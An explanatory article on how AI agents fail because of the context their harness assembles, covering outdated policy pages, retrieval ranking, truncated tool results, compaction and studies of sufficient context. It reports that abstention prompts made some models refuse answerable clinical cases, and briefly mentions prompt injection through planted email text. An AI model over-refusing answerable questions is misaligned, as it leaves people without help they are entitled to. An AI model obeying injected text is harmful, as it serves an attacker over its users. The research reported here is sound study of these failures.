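# When AI agents fail because of the context they are given

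## How an agent's context is assembled, and when a failure belongs to it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. It may look up an order, search a company's documents, run a command or send an email, and it reads the result of each action before choosing the next. The model has no direct view of the business it serves, so it acts on its context, which is everything it is given to read at one step: instructions, documents, tool results and the history of the work so far. Some agent failures come from poor reasoning about good material, while others happen because the material is missing, cut short or out of date. In those cases, even a capable model can take a wrong action that was reasonable given its context.

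A language model keeps nothing between calls. An assistant seems to remember what a user wrote a minute ago because that text is sent to the model again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI likewise calls each request to its models "independent and stateless". Both companies now offer to store a conversation on their own servers, but the earlier text still has to reach the model, and OpenAI bills it as input each time.

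The harness is the software that does the resending. It also assembles the model's context, runs its tools and carries out its actions. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) divides an agent into the base model and the harness, and traces many failures to how the harness exposes information rather than to the model's reasoning alone. Context assembly means selecting, ordering, shortening and inserting the material that makes up the context. The harness repeats this at every step, so an agent that makes fifty tool calls reads about fifty different contexts. Each must fit the context window, the most text the model can read at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

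In a hypothetical case, an online shop extends its return window from 30 days to 60 at the end of March. In June, a customer asks for a refund 45 days after delivery, which the new policy allows. But the shop never removed the old policy page from its document store. The harness puts that page into the context, and the agent refuses the refund. The old page is an outdated document, meaning a genuine document that was once correct but no longer applies.

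### The stages of assembly

The harness starts with instructions, which include a system prompt written by the developer, descriptions of the tools, and often rule files that a team keeps alongside its work. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes customer-service agents for food delivery at the Chinese company Meituan, where the business rules reach the model only through such text. When managers revise a refund procedure, the model stays the same and has to follow the new procedure from its input. This makes changes quick, but a stale line in the instructions affects every conversation. For example, someone at the shop may have typed "30 days" into the system prompt last year and updated only the policy page in April.

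Instructions can also fail to load. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with the same rules in eight set-ups, using nine tasks that each depended on one rule and running each task four times. Claude Code loads a rule file named CLAUDE.md but ignores one named AGENTS.md. With the rules in CLAUDE.md, it followed eight of the nine in every run. When the researchers renamed the file AGENTS.md, it no longer followed three of those eight in any run, although the model and the wording were unchanged.

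Most companies have more documents than fit in a prompt, so the harness searches a store of documents and places the results in the context, which is called retrieval. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, from September 2024, describes the usual procedure. Software splits the documents into chunks of no more than a few hundred tokens. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software converts it too and picks the chunks whose numbers are closest, often adding chunks that share exact words with the question, such as an error code. A reranking model may then score these chunks for relevance. Only a limited number go into the context; Anthropic kept 20 out of 150.

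Any of these steps can lose the 60-day policy. Splitting a document can separate a sentence from the context needed to understand it. Anthropic gives the example of a chunk that reports 3% revenue growth without naming the company or the quarter. In the shop, the heading "Valid until 31 March" could easily end up in one chunk and the 30-day limit in another. The cut-off can also exclude relevant documents. In Anthropic's experiments, 5.7% of relevant documents missed the top 20 when the search used embeddings alone, and 1.9% still missed it after all the company's improvements.

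Ranking is the most likely cause in the refund case, because the two policy pages are nearly identical and a similarity score doesn't favor the newer one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this effect with 468 questions about facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete currently plays for. The store held every version of each fact. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current version first for 92.5%. But the outdated version nearly always stayed among the first five results, and one of the two models that answered from the sorted results did worse than it had with the unsorted ones.

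The same confusion of versions occurs with technical manuals. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) tested 20 questions about particular software releases. Standard retrieval led to 11 correct answers, and retrieval that first filtered by version led to 20. A document for the wrong version can be worse than none. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with the programming library Torch, agents passed 71.1% of tasks without documentation and 37.8% with documentation for other versions. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends that retrieval come with "provenance and freshness guarantees". For the shop, this would mean that every policy page in the context comes with its source and some assurance that it is still in force.

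The refund agent also needs the delivery date, so it calls a tool that looks up the order. Tools can return very long results, and many harnesses shorten them. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses computer faults from records of low-level system activity. Over 720 runs, its harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results. It kept text up to a character limit and discarded the rest, so what survived depended only on position. Within the shortened results, one list reached the model in 4.7% of calls and a neighbouring list in 99.3%. The largest prompt took up only 5.75% of the context window, so the harness was not cutting text for lack of space. An order record shortened this way might keep the address and lose the delivery date.

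Such a loss does not always lead to a wrong answer. When the researchers reintroduced the cut under controlled conditions, the agent still named the process at fault in 15 of 15 runs, against 14 of 15 without the cut, because it could find the evidence by other routes. However, the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68. In a larger record from a live system, the agent had no other way to find the culprit, and it succeeded in none of five runs with the cut and three of six without it. These samples are small, and Sehgal and colleagues leave open how much of the drop in accuracy the cut explains. If a harness does not shorten results, they can overflow the context window. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) includes a case in which a user wanted a single database record, the agent fetched ten thousand, and the next request overflowed the window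 and crashed the agent.

In this field, memory means notes that persist outside the context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that write such notes as they work and read them back later, sometimes after a complete reset. Notes go out of date, as policy pages do. If the refund agent recorded a 30-day limit in January, the memory system should overwrite that note in April, but it must first match the new note to the old one. Murshed tested a system that overwrites a note when a new one is similar enough. It put the current fact first for 85.9% of questions when every note repeated the subject's full name, but for only 51.3% when later notes used short forms such as a surname. Notes can also fail to reach the tasks that need them. Zhang and colleagues compared three memory systems on related coding tasks, and the best got 79% of the shared material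 to every task that needed it on the first attempt.

History is the running record of messages, tool calls and results, to which the harness adds at each step. It preserves mistakes. Once the agent has told the customer that the limit is 30 days, that sentence appears in every later context, where it looks like an established point. The interface does not check the history. Anthropic's, for example, accepts earlier "replies" that Claude never wrote. The model also recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens grows, which Anthropic calls context rot. Harnesses therefore drop older turns, or divide the work among several agents that report to one another. But reports can go missing. In one campaign that Sehgal and colleagues examined, 98 of 554 worker agents passed nothing on, which looked the same as finding no fault.

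When the history grows too long, the harness replaces earlier parts with a shorter version, a process called compaction. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, offers several methods in its testing software Inspect, including a summary written by a model, the removal of old tool results, and simple trimming. The component that writes the shorter version is the summariser. In Claude Code, the summariser is the model itself, which condenses the conversation and continues from the summary plus the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. A standing rule, which is an instruction that limits how a task may be done and stays in force until someone withdraws it, can be lost this way. For example, a supervisor might write at the start of a long session that the agent must confirm the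 date of any policy before refusing a refund. After the agent has dealt with forty customers, a summary of open cases might well omit that instruction.

None of this requires anyone to intend harm. The shop wrote the 30-day page itself and meant it at the time. In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker plants text, such as a hidden instruction in an email, so that the harness will carry it into the context. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) makes a similar distinction between genuine evidence that has expired and evidence that someone fabricated to mislead.

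### Locating the fault

The transcript of the refund case contains a 30-day policy and a refusal, but this doesn't establish that the policy caused the refusal. The agent might have refused anyway, perhaps because the customer mentioned having opened the parcel. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that was merely present.

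The repair test settles that point by correcting the context, running the same model from the same moment, and checking whether the failure disappears. In the refund case, a tester would restore the conversation to the step before the refusal, replace the 30-day page with the 60-day page, change nothing else, and let the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (2026) applies a similar standard to diagnoses in general, counting a diagnosis as right exactly when the correction makes the agent succeed. Restarting the whole task would be less informative because the new run may diverge for unrelated reasons. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore keeps all earlier steps fixed and changes only the context at a single decision.

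Restoring the exact state of an earlier run is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and restarted from copies that passed their own check for an exact match. When simulated tools failed at random 20% of the time, 20 of the 24 restarts departed from the original run, because the copies omitted the position of the random number generator. Saving that position removed the discrepancy. The experiment didn't use a model, so it doesn't estimate how often real agents would be affected, but it is a good reason to compare the run with corrected context to a restart with the original context, and to repeat both. External systems need to be restored too. If the agent has already marked the refund as denied in the order system, correcting the policy page but leaving that entry in place creates a situation that would never have arisen.

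A fair repair also supplies only what the harness should have delivered in the first place, which here is the policy in force. Almost any failure disappears if the tester adds the right answer to the context. Adding "grant this refund" would fix this one whatever its cause, so the result would not show whether the policy page was to blame.

The exchange test keeps the faulty context and changes the model. If other capable models also refuse the refund, the context is probably at fault. If they grant it or ask for a newer policy, the first model has a weakness that the others lack. Outdated documents tend to mislead all models. Ahmed and colleagues found that a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. Four other models, told to follow the document, were also misled in every subject tested, at rates from 17% to 91%. Because these rates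 vary so widely, the exchange test should compare how often each model fails, not just count how many models fail. Even if every model fails, the models may still be at fault, because they may share a tendency to trust whatever the harness supplies.

The conduct test is whether the action was reasonable given what the context contained. A careful reader can apply it without running the agent again, by setting aside anything learned afterwards. Jiang and colleagues do this with real refund conversations, judging each decision against the policy in force at the time and the exact input the model had. In one conversation from Saudi Arabia, a frustrated customer never learned the status of a refund and saw an order card from the wrong restaurant. The reviewers classed the agent's behaviour as correct despite the poor outcome, because the tool that identifies orders had returned nothing, and the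 agent's rules then allowed it only to ask the customer to pick the order.

All of this requires a record of the exact context, which many systems do not keep. Zhang and colleagues point out that a file's name and location do not identify what the agent read, since the contents may have changed. Ordinary logs record the tool result as the harness delivered it, so they do not show whether anything was lost before the result was logged.

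Small changes to the refund case are enough to make the tests disagree. The outcomes below are hypothetical and show how this happens.

| What the context holds | Repair | Exchange | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30-day page, undated | Refusal disappears | Other models refuse too | Reasonable |
| The 30-day page, headed "Valid until 31 March" | Refusal disappears | Some refuse, some ask for the current policy | Unreasonable |
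| Both pages, with the 60-day page marked as current | Refusal disappears once the old page is gone | Most grant the refund | Unreasonable |
| The 60-day page alone | Nothing to correct | Others grant the refund | Unreasonable |

The context is at fault when it contains the undated page, and the model is at fault when the context contains only the 60-day page. In cases between these two, either a better context or a better model would have prevented the failure, so it should not be blamed on just one of them. The repair test identifies a change that works, and the conduct test helps in judging how far to trust the model the next time its context is poor.

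A second conversation in Jiang and colleagues' report also involves both a tool fault and model errors. A customer had paid for desserts from one restaurant, but the order tool kept returning a three-day-old order from another. The agent reported on the old order, and when the customer objected, it acknowledged the objection but attached the same old order for confirmation. A correct tool result would very probably have prevented this, but the customer's correction was also in the context, and the reviewers confirmed a failure. They left the division between tool and model to a later stage, which reruns cases with the model, the instructions and the tools varied separately where feasible, and which may end with the label "unknown". When the earliest defect in a mixed case lies in a tool, the company's rule is that engineers repair the tool and the model's later errors do not become training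 examples. That is sensible for training because it avoids teaching a model to work around broken software, but the later errors still matter to a shop deciding whether to let an agent refuse refunds unsupervised.

### Three hard cases

Sometimes the context is incomplete and the model should have noticed. An undated policy page is a mild example, since a careful clerk might have checked it before turning a customer away. A missing input is a stronger one, as when a model describes a picture that never arrived. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes insufficient context from a "context miss", in which the agent overlooks information that is present. It also counts confident conclusions as context misses when the agent cites no supporting evidence for them. Under that definition, the model can be blamed for a gap in its context as soon as it answers without hesitation. This seems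 right when the gap is visible, as with an empty tool result, but harsh when the context looks complete, as when a policy page gives a 30-day limit and nothing on the page indicates that a newer one exists.

Summarisers cause a different difficulty, because they are usually models themselves. If a summary omits the supervisor's rule about checking policy dates, the agent's refusal of the refund is reasonable given what it was shown, and restoring the rule would fix the failure. Both results point to the context, but a language model wrote that context, quite possibly the same model that then acted on it. "Outside the model" is therefore ambiguous, because the fault lies outside the call that refused the refund but inside the earlier call that wrote the summary. Replacing the summariser while keeping the agent, or the reverse, can show which call matters more.

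The remaining difficult case is an agent that breaks a rule it can see. One of Zhang and colleagues' nine tasks depended on a rule that the file described as having the highest priority. No agent obeyed it in any run, even when the harness had loaded the file properly, and two different models failed alike in the same harness. The exchange test would attribute this failure to the context, while the conduct test would attribute it to the models. Moving the rule, rewording it or removing text that competes with it might be enough to fix the problem. Ordering is part of context assembly, so if the refund agent overlooks a 60-day policy on the fortieth page of its context but applies it correctly when it is on the first, the harness has contributed to the failure. The shop can easily reorder the pages, but its model will still be prone to missing rules that are in its context.

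## Retrieval that returns too little: the study of sufficient context

The repair test examines one failure at a time. Another method sorts many retrieval failures at once by checking whether the retrieved text held enough information to answer the question. If not, retrieval fell short; otherwise, the error came later. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to separate failures this way. Earlier work mostly assessed whether retrieved text was relevant, but relevant text may not contain the answer.

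The study defines a context as sufficient if it contains all the information necessary for a definitive answer. Formally, a question Q has sufficient context C if and only if there is some answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ could answer the question, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a place. The reader may combine facts from different passages but may not supply missing links between them. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. The definition doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a harness could apply it to live questions whose answers are not yet known.

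*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a later summary by two of the researchers, gives an example using the question of which famous laboratory housed Room 404, the supposed origin of the "Page Not Found" error code. A passage placing the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient, while one explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page, perhaps because of a typing mistake, is on the right topic but insufficient because it doesn't name the laboratory.

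To label cases in bulk, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each question's context was sufficient. It was right on 93% of 115 cases that people had already labelled. This figure may overstate how well models can make that judgement. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) built pairs of similar-looking cases, one sufficient and one insufficient, for example by swapping one necessary passage for a related one. A frontier model ranked the sufficient case higher only 78.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their scorer, which combines three small components and runs before the model answers, reached 83.7%.

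Insufficient context was common even in standard test sets. Each question in Musique requires two to four linked facts, and the set comes with its own passages. The rater judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions sampled. In FreshQA, where people had picked supporting web pages by hand, the figure was 22.6%.

### The cost of abstaining

Joren and colleagues tested models from mid-2024, chiefly GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old. When the context was insufficient, these models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, but they still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a fair chance. In other cases the model already knew the answer from training, or the context supplied one missing fact and the model knew the rest. Mistakes by the rater also accounted for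 some cases.

A harness that abstains whenever the context is insufficient will discard many correct answers. On Musique, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly. Abstaining on all of them would lose about 34 correct answers in every 100 questions and prevent at most 21 wrong ones.

Models are right less often when the answer is not public knowledge. The researchers chose the 115 hand-labelled cases to depend heavily on the context. Models correctly answered only 8% to 23% of those with insufficient context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave about four wrong answers for every right one on these cases. A shop's refund policy is closer to this situation, because a model is unlikely to have learned it in training. "Is this refund allowed?" is also a yes-or-no question, so an agent could be right half the time by luck, but most shops would need it to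 be right more often.

Joren and colleagues propose a method for deciding when a system should abstain from answering. The model first estimates how likely its answer is to be correct, and a smaller model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) combines the two into a predicted risk of error, and the system abstains when the risk passes a threshold. The operator sets this threshold, so a hospital could accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones. Among the questions the system answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. However, with the smaller model Gemma 2 27B answering questions from Musique, adding the sufficiency label brought no improvement over using the model's confidence estimate alone.

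A yes-or-no label also puts passages that narrow down the answer in the same group as passages that are no help, as *CLADE* (2026) points out. If a policy page states only that returns are open "for at least 30 days", the refund agent cannot settle a request made on day 45, but it can safely approve one made on day 20.

Simply supplying text seems to make models less willing to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and on 52% with it. Training can also make models abstain less. *EchoSpec* (2026) describes search agents trained with a reward for matching the correct answer exactly, which scores an abstention no better than a wrong answer. Within 100 training steps, abstention on questions whose evidence had been deleted fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

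### Newer models

Recent work finds the same weakness, though its extent varies greatly between models. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient evidence. They also refused up to 29.7% of the 300 questions they could have answered from the documents. Larger models were not always better at withholding an answer when the evidence was insufficient. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered more of these cases than the 14-billion version, though it also refused fewer of the sufficient ones.

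Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four open models related evidence that lacked the text of the answer. In most trials, the conversation also contained a wrong answer the model had given earlier. Gemma 4 abstained in 42.6% of cases and Nemotron 3 Nano in 0.2%. A harness that relies on the model to notice missing evidence may therefore work with one model and fail when the developer switches to another.

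The leading commercial models do better at noticing when evidence is missing entirely. In a small test in *EviScope* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash, prompted to check its evidence first, abstained every time the evidence was removed. Realistic gaps are harder. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on clinical questions, many with information missing. Overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7% when the models were prompted to list what evidence they had and what was missing, and to avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if the evidence was not enough.

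But the prompt also made the models abstain when nothing was missing. On complete cases, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5's share barely fell, while Gemini's fell by 58 percentage points. Abstaining therefore still reduces correct answers in at least some successors to the models that Joren and colleagues tested. The size of the prompt's benefit is also uncertain, because another model scored the answers. When Afrasyab had a second model score them, the reduction shrank from 24.7 points to 13.1.

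### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent can respond to a gap in its context by searching again, which the single-search systems of 2024 could not do. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) removed the passages that supported the answer and let Qwen3.5-Plus search up to eight times. On 400 Musique questions, the agent declined to answer 72.8%, answered 17.5% wrongly and answered 9.8% correctly. These results look much better than those from 2024, but the model, the prompts and the method of creating gaps all differ, so repeated search may not explain the improvement.

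Similarity search always returns the closest passages it has, however poor the match. When Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a keyword search that could require or exclude exact terms, refusals on Musique rose to 80.8% and wrong answers fell to 11.0%. They think this is because repeated failures with explicit search terms are a clearer sign that the information does not exist.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent models on hard research questions, with four attempts at each. The models solved 26.1% on average with no search tool, but 6.2% when they had a search tool and every supporting document had been removed. The paper treats this drop as a failure, on the grounds that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its search finds nothing, whereas Zeng and colleagues count refusal as correct in that situation. The score in *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't distinguish a refusal from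 a wrong answer, so some of the drop may be proper caution. For an agent that issues refunds, refusing would usually be better than answering from memory.

Agents also stop searching too soon. In *HALT* (2026), a separate model checked whether the evidence found so far covered the question. A search agent with 7 billion parameters stopped before passing that check on 51% of questions from HotpotQA, a set based on Wikipedia, and on 79% of those from Musique. Google now sells a system with such a check built in. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a component that compares the retrieved text with the request, identifies what is missing and starts another search for it. If a doctor asks about medication, diet and allergies and the first search finds nothing on allergies, the next one looks for terms such as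 "rashes". The system answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. Google reports accuracy gains of up to 34% over standard retrieval, but this compares whole systems and doesn't measure how much the sufficiency check contributes.

### Errors that better retrieval does not fix

Models also make mistakes when the context is sufficient. On the hand-labelled cases with sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong 14.3% of the time and GPT-4o 12.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong only 3.2% of the time but abstained on another 11.1%. Pagadala and colleagues found a similar spread in newer models. Given passages that contained the answer, three of their four models were right more than 90% of the time, while the fourth, Nemotron, was right 73.2% of the time. When the conversation also included a confident wrong answer that Nemotron had given earlier, its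 accuracy fell to 57.2%.

An agent's search can also find a document without the agent getting it into its context. Pagadala and colleagues' search agents saw a list of titles and short previews and had to choose which pages to open. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of relevant documents found by 8.6 points, but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Even when the right page was at the top of the first list, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Placing the decisive passage directly in the context raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with placing an unhelpful passage there. Yet in 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage in its context, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and then returned no answer.

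The harness can also overturn a good answer from the model. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced evidence through an automatic fact-checker. With small document stores, the system wrongly labelled 34 claims "not enough information", although the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained in 15 of those 33 cases. In the other 18, it reached a definite verdict, but the program's validation rules overturned it. Someone who saw only the final label would probably have blamed the search. Retrieval still mattered, because accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the researchers switched to the full document collections, and repeated searching did not recover the loss.

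A sufficient context can also be false. The definition requires only that the text support a definite answer, so the shop's 30-day policy page is sufficient even though it is outdated. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models by replacing the correct answer in a genuine passage with a plausible wrong one. Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was unsound did not protect them. *CLADE* notes that the same approach worked when passages were missing.

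A sufficiency check would pass the altered passage because nothing is missing from it. Detecting the error requires information from outside the passage, such as a date, a trusted source or a conflicting document. If the harness delivers both of the shop's policy pages without marking which is in force, the context is contradictory and therefore insufficient, and a good check should catch it.

### The stage at which errors begin

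An engineer who knows that the context was insufficient still has to find out what to repair. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) sort errors into 16 types across four stages: splitting documents into chunks, retrieving chunks, reranking them, and generating the answer. They built a typical single-search system and ran it on 3,108 questions about finance, law and medicine. It got 832 wrong, and an automatic classifier assigned each error to a stage. They then split documents at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length, passed more chunks to the model, and ran the questions again.

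| Stage | Errors before repairs | Errors after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |

About two-thirds of the original errors began before the model wrote anything. The repairs more than halved these errors, but generation errors rose slightly, probably because some questions that used to fail at an earlier step now reached the model with adequate text and failed there. Generation then accounted for more than half of the remaining errors.

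The split of errors between stages is approximate. The researchers also classified 377 errors by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs 57.8% of the time. The classifier attributed 122 of these errors to generation and the researchers only 93, so the table may overstate the model's share. The proportions also depend on the documents. A second test set, made of self-contained paragraphs, produced no splitting errors. This system also searched only once, whereas an agent's error may start in any of several searches.

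Assigning an error to an early stage does not rule out fault in the model, either. In one example, the question was which of two defendants had received the longer prison sentence. Retrieval found passages giving both prison terms, but the reranker dropped the one that gave the first defendant's eight years. The model answered that the second defendant's four years was longer, while noting that its context did not mention the first defendant's sentence. Leung and colleagues class this as a reranking error, and restoring the dropped passage might well have fixed it. By the conduct test the model was also at fault, because it said the information was missing and answered anyway.

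## Outdated documents: Amazon's internal wiki and a test on 317 reversed facts

A context can contain a complete answer that is out of date. In March 2026, Amazon disclosed an incident at its online store in which an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company's statement doesn't describe the advice, the wiki page or the damage. Amazon said this was the only recent incident, out of several, that involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI.

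Amazon published the statement to rebut press coverage. The Financial Times story *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* had quoted a briefing note for an internal meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that this reference was deleted before the meeting and that the newspaper also saw the version without it. The note did not identify the incidents the meeting would discuss, so it neither supports nor contradicts Amazon's account of the wiki.

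Amazon's website and app also failed for nearly six hours on 5 March, leaving many customers unable to check out. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment", although the headline of Roytburg's article links the site's crashes to the wiki advice. In its later statement, Amazon called the incidents "separate, unrelated operational issues" and didn't identify the one that involved the wiki.

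The AI tool only gave advice, and an engineer decided to act on it. The engineer could have checked the advice first, though it is unclear whether the tool showed where it came from. Amazon blamed systems that let one engineer's error spread further than it should have, rather than the tool or the wiki. The word "inferred" also means that the wiki may never have stated the advice outright and the model may have added a mistake of its own. Without the tool's exact context, nobody outside Amazon can run the repair test or judge whether the advice was reasonable. Experiments can avoid this problem because they control what the model reads.

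### Correct answers lost to old documents

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 "knowledge reversals", questions whose official answer had changed, in medicine (87), law (100), software (60) and platform policy (70). In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. Each question has an old answer and a current one, each supported by a "document", a single dated sentence based on an official source.

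The model first answers without any document. The researchers then add the outdated one and ask again, counting only the questions that the model got right the first time. If E is the set of those questions, the error rate is

P = (questions in E answered wrongly with the outdated document) / (questions in E)

This avoids blaming the document for errors the model would have made anyway. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its verdicts matched the final human labels on 185 of 200 responses.

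In the mildest condition, the prompt included the document and its year but no instruction to follow it. Llama-3.1-8B changed 30% of its correct medical answers to wrong ones, and Qwen2.5-7B changed 37%. When the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their existing knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. These are small, older models, and each rate comes from only about 50 medical questions, but the effect of the instruction is too large and consistent to be chance.

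Developers have good reason to give such an instruction because a model's own knowledge also goes out of date. GPT-4o correctly answered every question about long-settled medical reversals but only 76% of those about recent ones. Current documents largely fix this. When given the up-to-date sentence, six Qwen and Llama models corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers they had got wrong without it and kept all the answers they had got right. The models therefore readily follow both current and outdated documents.

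Newer and larger models also lose correct answers when given an outdated document. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. With one, it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It lost a smaller share outside medicine (12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy), though these samples are small. Among the open models, Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers when told to follow the document, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B lost 66%. In software, the larger model lost less, 17% against 29%.

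An outdated document can do more harm than no document. In *HoH* (2025), an earlier benchmark, models did worse when retrieval returned only outdated passages than when it returned nothing relevant. The danger may be even greater for private information such as a company's wiki. Ahmed and colleagues measured how often a document overrides an answer the model already has, but a model has usually never learned a company's internal procedures, so it has no answer of its own to check the outdated page against.

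### Publication dates and end dates

An obvious remedy is to show the model how old a document is. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 reversals for which official sources establish when the earlier recommendation stopped applying. Each model saw the same document, question, two answer options and instructions twice, and only the stated current date changed. The document was still valid on one date and had expired by the other.

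A model that handles this perfectly gives the old answer while the document is valid and the new answer afterwards. The researchers score it by the gap

G = (rate of old answers while valid) − (rate of old answers after expiry)

A gap of 1 is perfect, and 0 means changing the date made no difference overall. In a repeat of the test, the document explicitly stated when it stopped being valid, either in a sentence or in a small table.

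| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Given only dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of 50 cases. It switched in all 50 when the context included a stated end of validity for the old answer.

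A further experiment on the two large models confirmed that they were using the present date. When the researchers copied a model's internal activity at the present date from the prompt with the valid document into the prompt with the expired one, the preference for the old answer returned almost in full. Copying the activity at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, changed almost nothing. The experiment used at most 20 cases per model, all chosen because the model had already switched correctly.

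Ahmed and colleagues correctly conclude that models don't reliably work out from ordinary dates whether evidence still applies, but the context is partly to blame. Given a document from 2015 and a question from 2026, a careful human reader who hadn't heard of the change couldn't tell whether the document was still in force either, since plenty of eleven-year-old guidance is. In the dates-only condition, the context lacked a fact it should have contained. The small models' errors are different, because those models often gave the wrong answer even when the context included the end date.

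The harness should therefore supply today's date, the period in which each document applies and, if the document has been superseded, a pointer to its replacement. An agent can tell whether a document still applies from "Valid until 31 March", but not from "Published in January" alone. Many internal pages have no recorded end date, and the harness should mark them as such, perhaps with the date on which a named person last confirmed the page.

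This information has to be in the context when the model answers. When asked in a separate prompt to classify the medical documents, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated ones "superseded", but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Yet when it had to answer questions from the outdated documents and follow them, it still gave the old answer to 32 of the 53 questions examined.

A vague warning that a tool has changed does little to help agents. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on tools that changed without notice. In one case, an agent had scheduled a meeting by listing people under "attendees", and the calendar service then renamed that field "guests". The service still accepted requests with the old name but stored a meeting with no participants. Agents that had used the earlier version succeeded on 46% of tasks after such changes, even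 though they could find complete documentation with one search. Adding a version number and a dated notice that the service had changed raised the success rate only to 50%.

The notice indicated that something had changed but not which habit had become wrong, so it resembles a publication date more than an end date. When Xu and colleagues put the current documentation next to the user's request, success rose to 99%. With the same documentation in the system prompt or the tool description, success was only 54% to 55%. A harness should therefore put a document's end date where the model will use it, and the safest place is probably beside the passage or the question.

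### Why similarity search cannot tell versions apart

Before a label can help, retrieval has to find the right version. Embedding search usually compares the question's list of numbers, q, with a document's list, d, by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The formula has no term for time. The lists could in principle encode it, but *TEMPS* (2026) points out that the models used for this kind of search were not trained to make temporal distinctions.

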